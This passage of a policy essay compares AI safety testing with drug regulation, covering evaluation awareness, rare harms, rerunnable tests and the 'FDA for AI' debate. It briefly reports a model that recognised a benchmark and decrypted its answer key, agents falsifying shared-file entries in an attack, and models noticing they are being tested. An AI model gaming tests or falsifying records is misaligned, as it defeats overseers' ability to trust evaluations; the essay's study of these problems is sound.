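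Recalculating a developer's results can't correct for any of this. At least one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research wants evaluators to see a model's unedited reasoning and internal states, and to have the same tools as the developer's staff for suppressing test awareness. Apollo tests models for a living and stands to gain from such access, but the request is reasonable because an ordinary user could not have run the o3 experiment.

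### Harms too rare or too large for a trial

Some dangerous behavior is so rare that a test of normal size will probably miss it. Heidari and colleagues report that on two of the 1,266 difficult web research problems in BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. A test with 100 such problems would have had about an 85% chance of missing this behavior.

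A tester would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a million runs. If people gave the model 100 million tasks a day, the behavior would occur about 100 times a day.

Drugs have the same problem, and regulators handle it by watching for reports of harm after approval. Posicor, a blood pressure drug, was on sale for a year before Roche withdrew it. Under this approach, some patients are injured before regulators learn of the danger, which is tolerable when each case harms one patient and withdrawal stops the harm. Waiting for reports makes much less sense for a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, because the first case might already be a disaster.

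Nobody can run a trial whose endpoint is a disaster caused by AI. Testers therefore measure something related, such as whether a model can find security holes. This is a surrogate endpoint, like amyloid plaques in the aducanumab trials, but no later trial can ethically confirm that it predicts the harm.

### What is easier to check in AI

Nobody can rerun RECORD, but a reviewer who has the tasks and the exact model version can rerun an AI test. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 2,000 similar tasks, the margin would fall to about 2 points, and the reviewer wouldn't have to recruit anyone. Drug trials need randomization because no patient can be in both groups at once, but a reviewer can give two models identical prompts, or test one model with and without its safeguards.

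AI tests can also produce better records than drug trials. Duke's physicians could not find heart attacks that no doctor had reported, but the transcript of a test run should contain every command the model gave and every reply it received. Agents can falsify entries in shared files, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, so reviewers should prefer logs that the model can't edit.

Reviewers could measure how recognizable a developer's test is with EvalDetectBench, which works with any test built for Inspect and collects new transcripts from each model. The scores should be interpreted carefully, because about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed depended on which model had produced them.

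### The case against an "FDA for AI"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced AI models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. Trump soon postponed a much milder executive order, even though its draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). As of October, supporters of the idea still included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

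*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, makes three main objections, the first of which is delay. The FDA approved its first beta blocker, a common heart drug, three years after Europe did, and the essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, while an AI model may be replaced after 10 to 15 months.

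That comparison is misleading, because most of those 10 to 15 years go to research and trials. The FDA's review of a standard new drug takes about ten months, which would still be far too long for a model. The executive order that Trump signed in June asks for up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), and Hassabis proposed the same limit. Thirty days is 7% to 10% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. That delay is a real drawback, especially for people who would use the model to defend computer networks, but it is bearable.

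A time limit helps only if companies know what they have to show. *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the supposedly voluntary American program had already become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials running it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raised a similar doubt about who would set the criteria.

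The second objection is that approval favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic projects. But the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed his plan within a day, which won't reassure people who suspect it favors established companies. Carpenter and Ezell also think approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, and critics fear that approval would make that concentration permanent.

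The third objection is constitutional. Models produce text, and requiring permission before publication is a *prior restraint*, which American courts rarely allow. This argument is strongest against a rule based on the opinions a model expresses, and weaker against one based on whether it can hack into a bank. In the 2015 Amarin case, the court protected the company's truthful statements about Vascepa, its fish-oil capsule, without removing the FDA's power to decide which drugs may be sold. The case offers only partial guidance for AI because drugs, unlike models, don't produce text.

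Supporters of a veto can point to the June shutdown. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a federal agency that could block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory tests (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Rasser argues that the United States got a ban anyway, through a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern, and that an agency with published procedures would be harder to capture or politicize. He is probably right that such an agency would be better than improvised bans. But the Tzield dispute shows that a political appointee can still hold up a decision at an agency with a statute, written procedures and a scientific staff.

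### Reviewing data without licensing models

European regulators have long had the power to refuse a drug, but have not routinely received data they could reanalyze. AI regulation could instead let an outsider see the data behind a developer's safety claims without giving anyone the power to block a model.

Reviewing data also avoids many of the problems with Carpenter and Ezell's conditions. The reviewer needs to know exactly which version the developer tested, but she doesn't need a general definition of a new model. She checks whether the reported result follows from the runs, so she doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The responsible firm is whichever one published the result. Evaluation awareness remains a problem, so she would need some access to the model as well as the files.

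Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Carpenter and Ezell's account of the FDA supports her, since drug companies run expensive trials largely because approval depends on them. An AI developer that risks nothing by testing less could run fewer tests and so have less to hand over. A law could counter this without a veto by requiring a minimum set of tests and publication of the reviewers' findings, and by penalizing false statements.

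Access could also turn into licensing, as Hyperdimensional says the voluntary program did. A clause saying that this is not the intent would offer little protection if officials could still ask a company to delay a release. They would lose that opportunity if developers delivered the files on the day of release, but reviewers would then find a faulty test only after people had started using the model.
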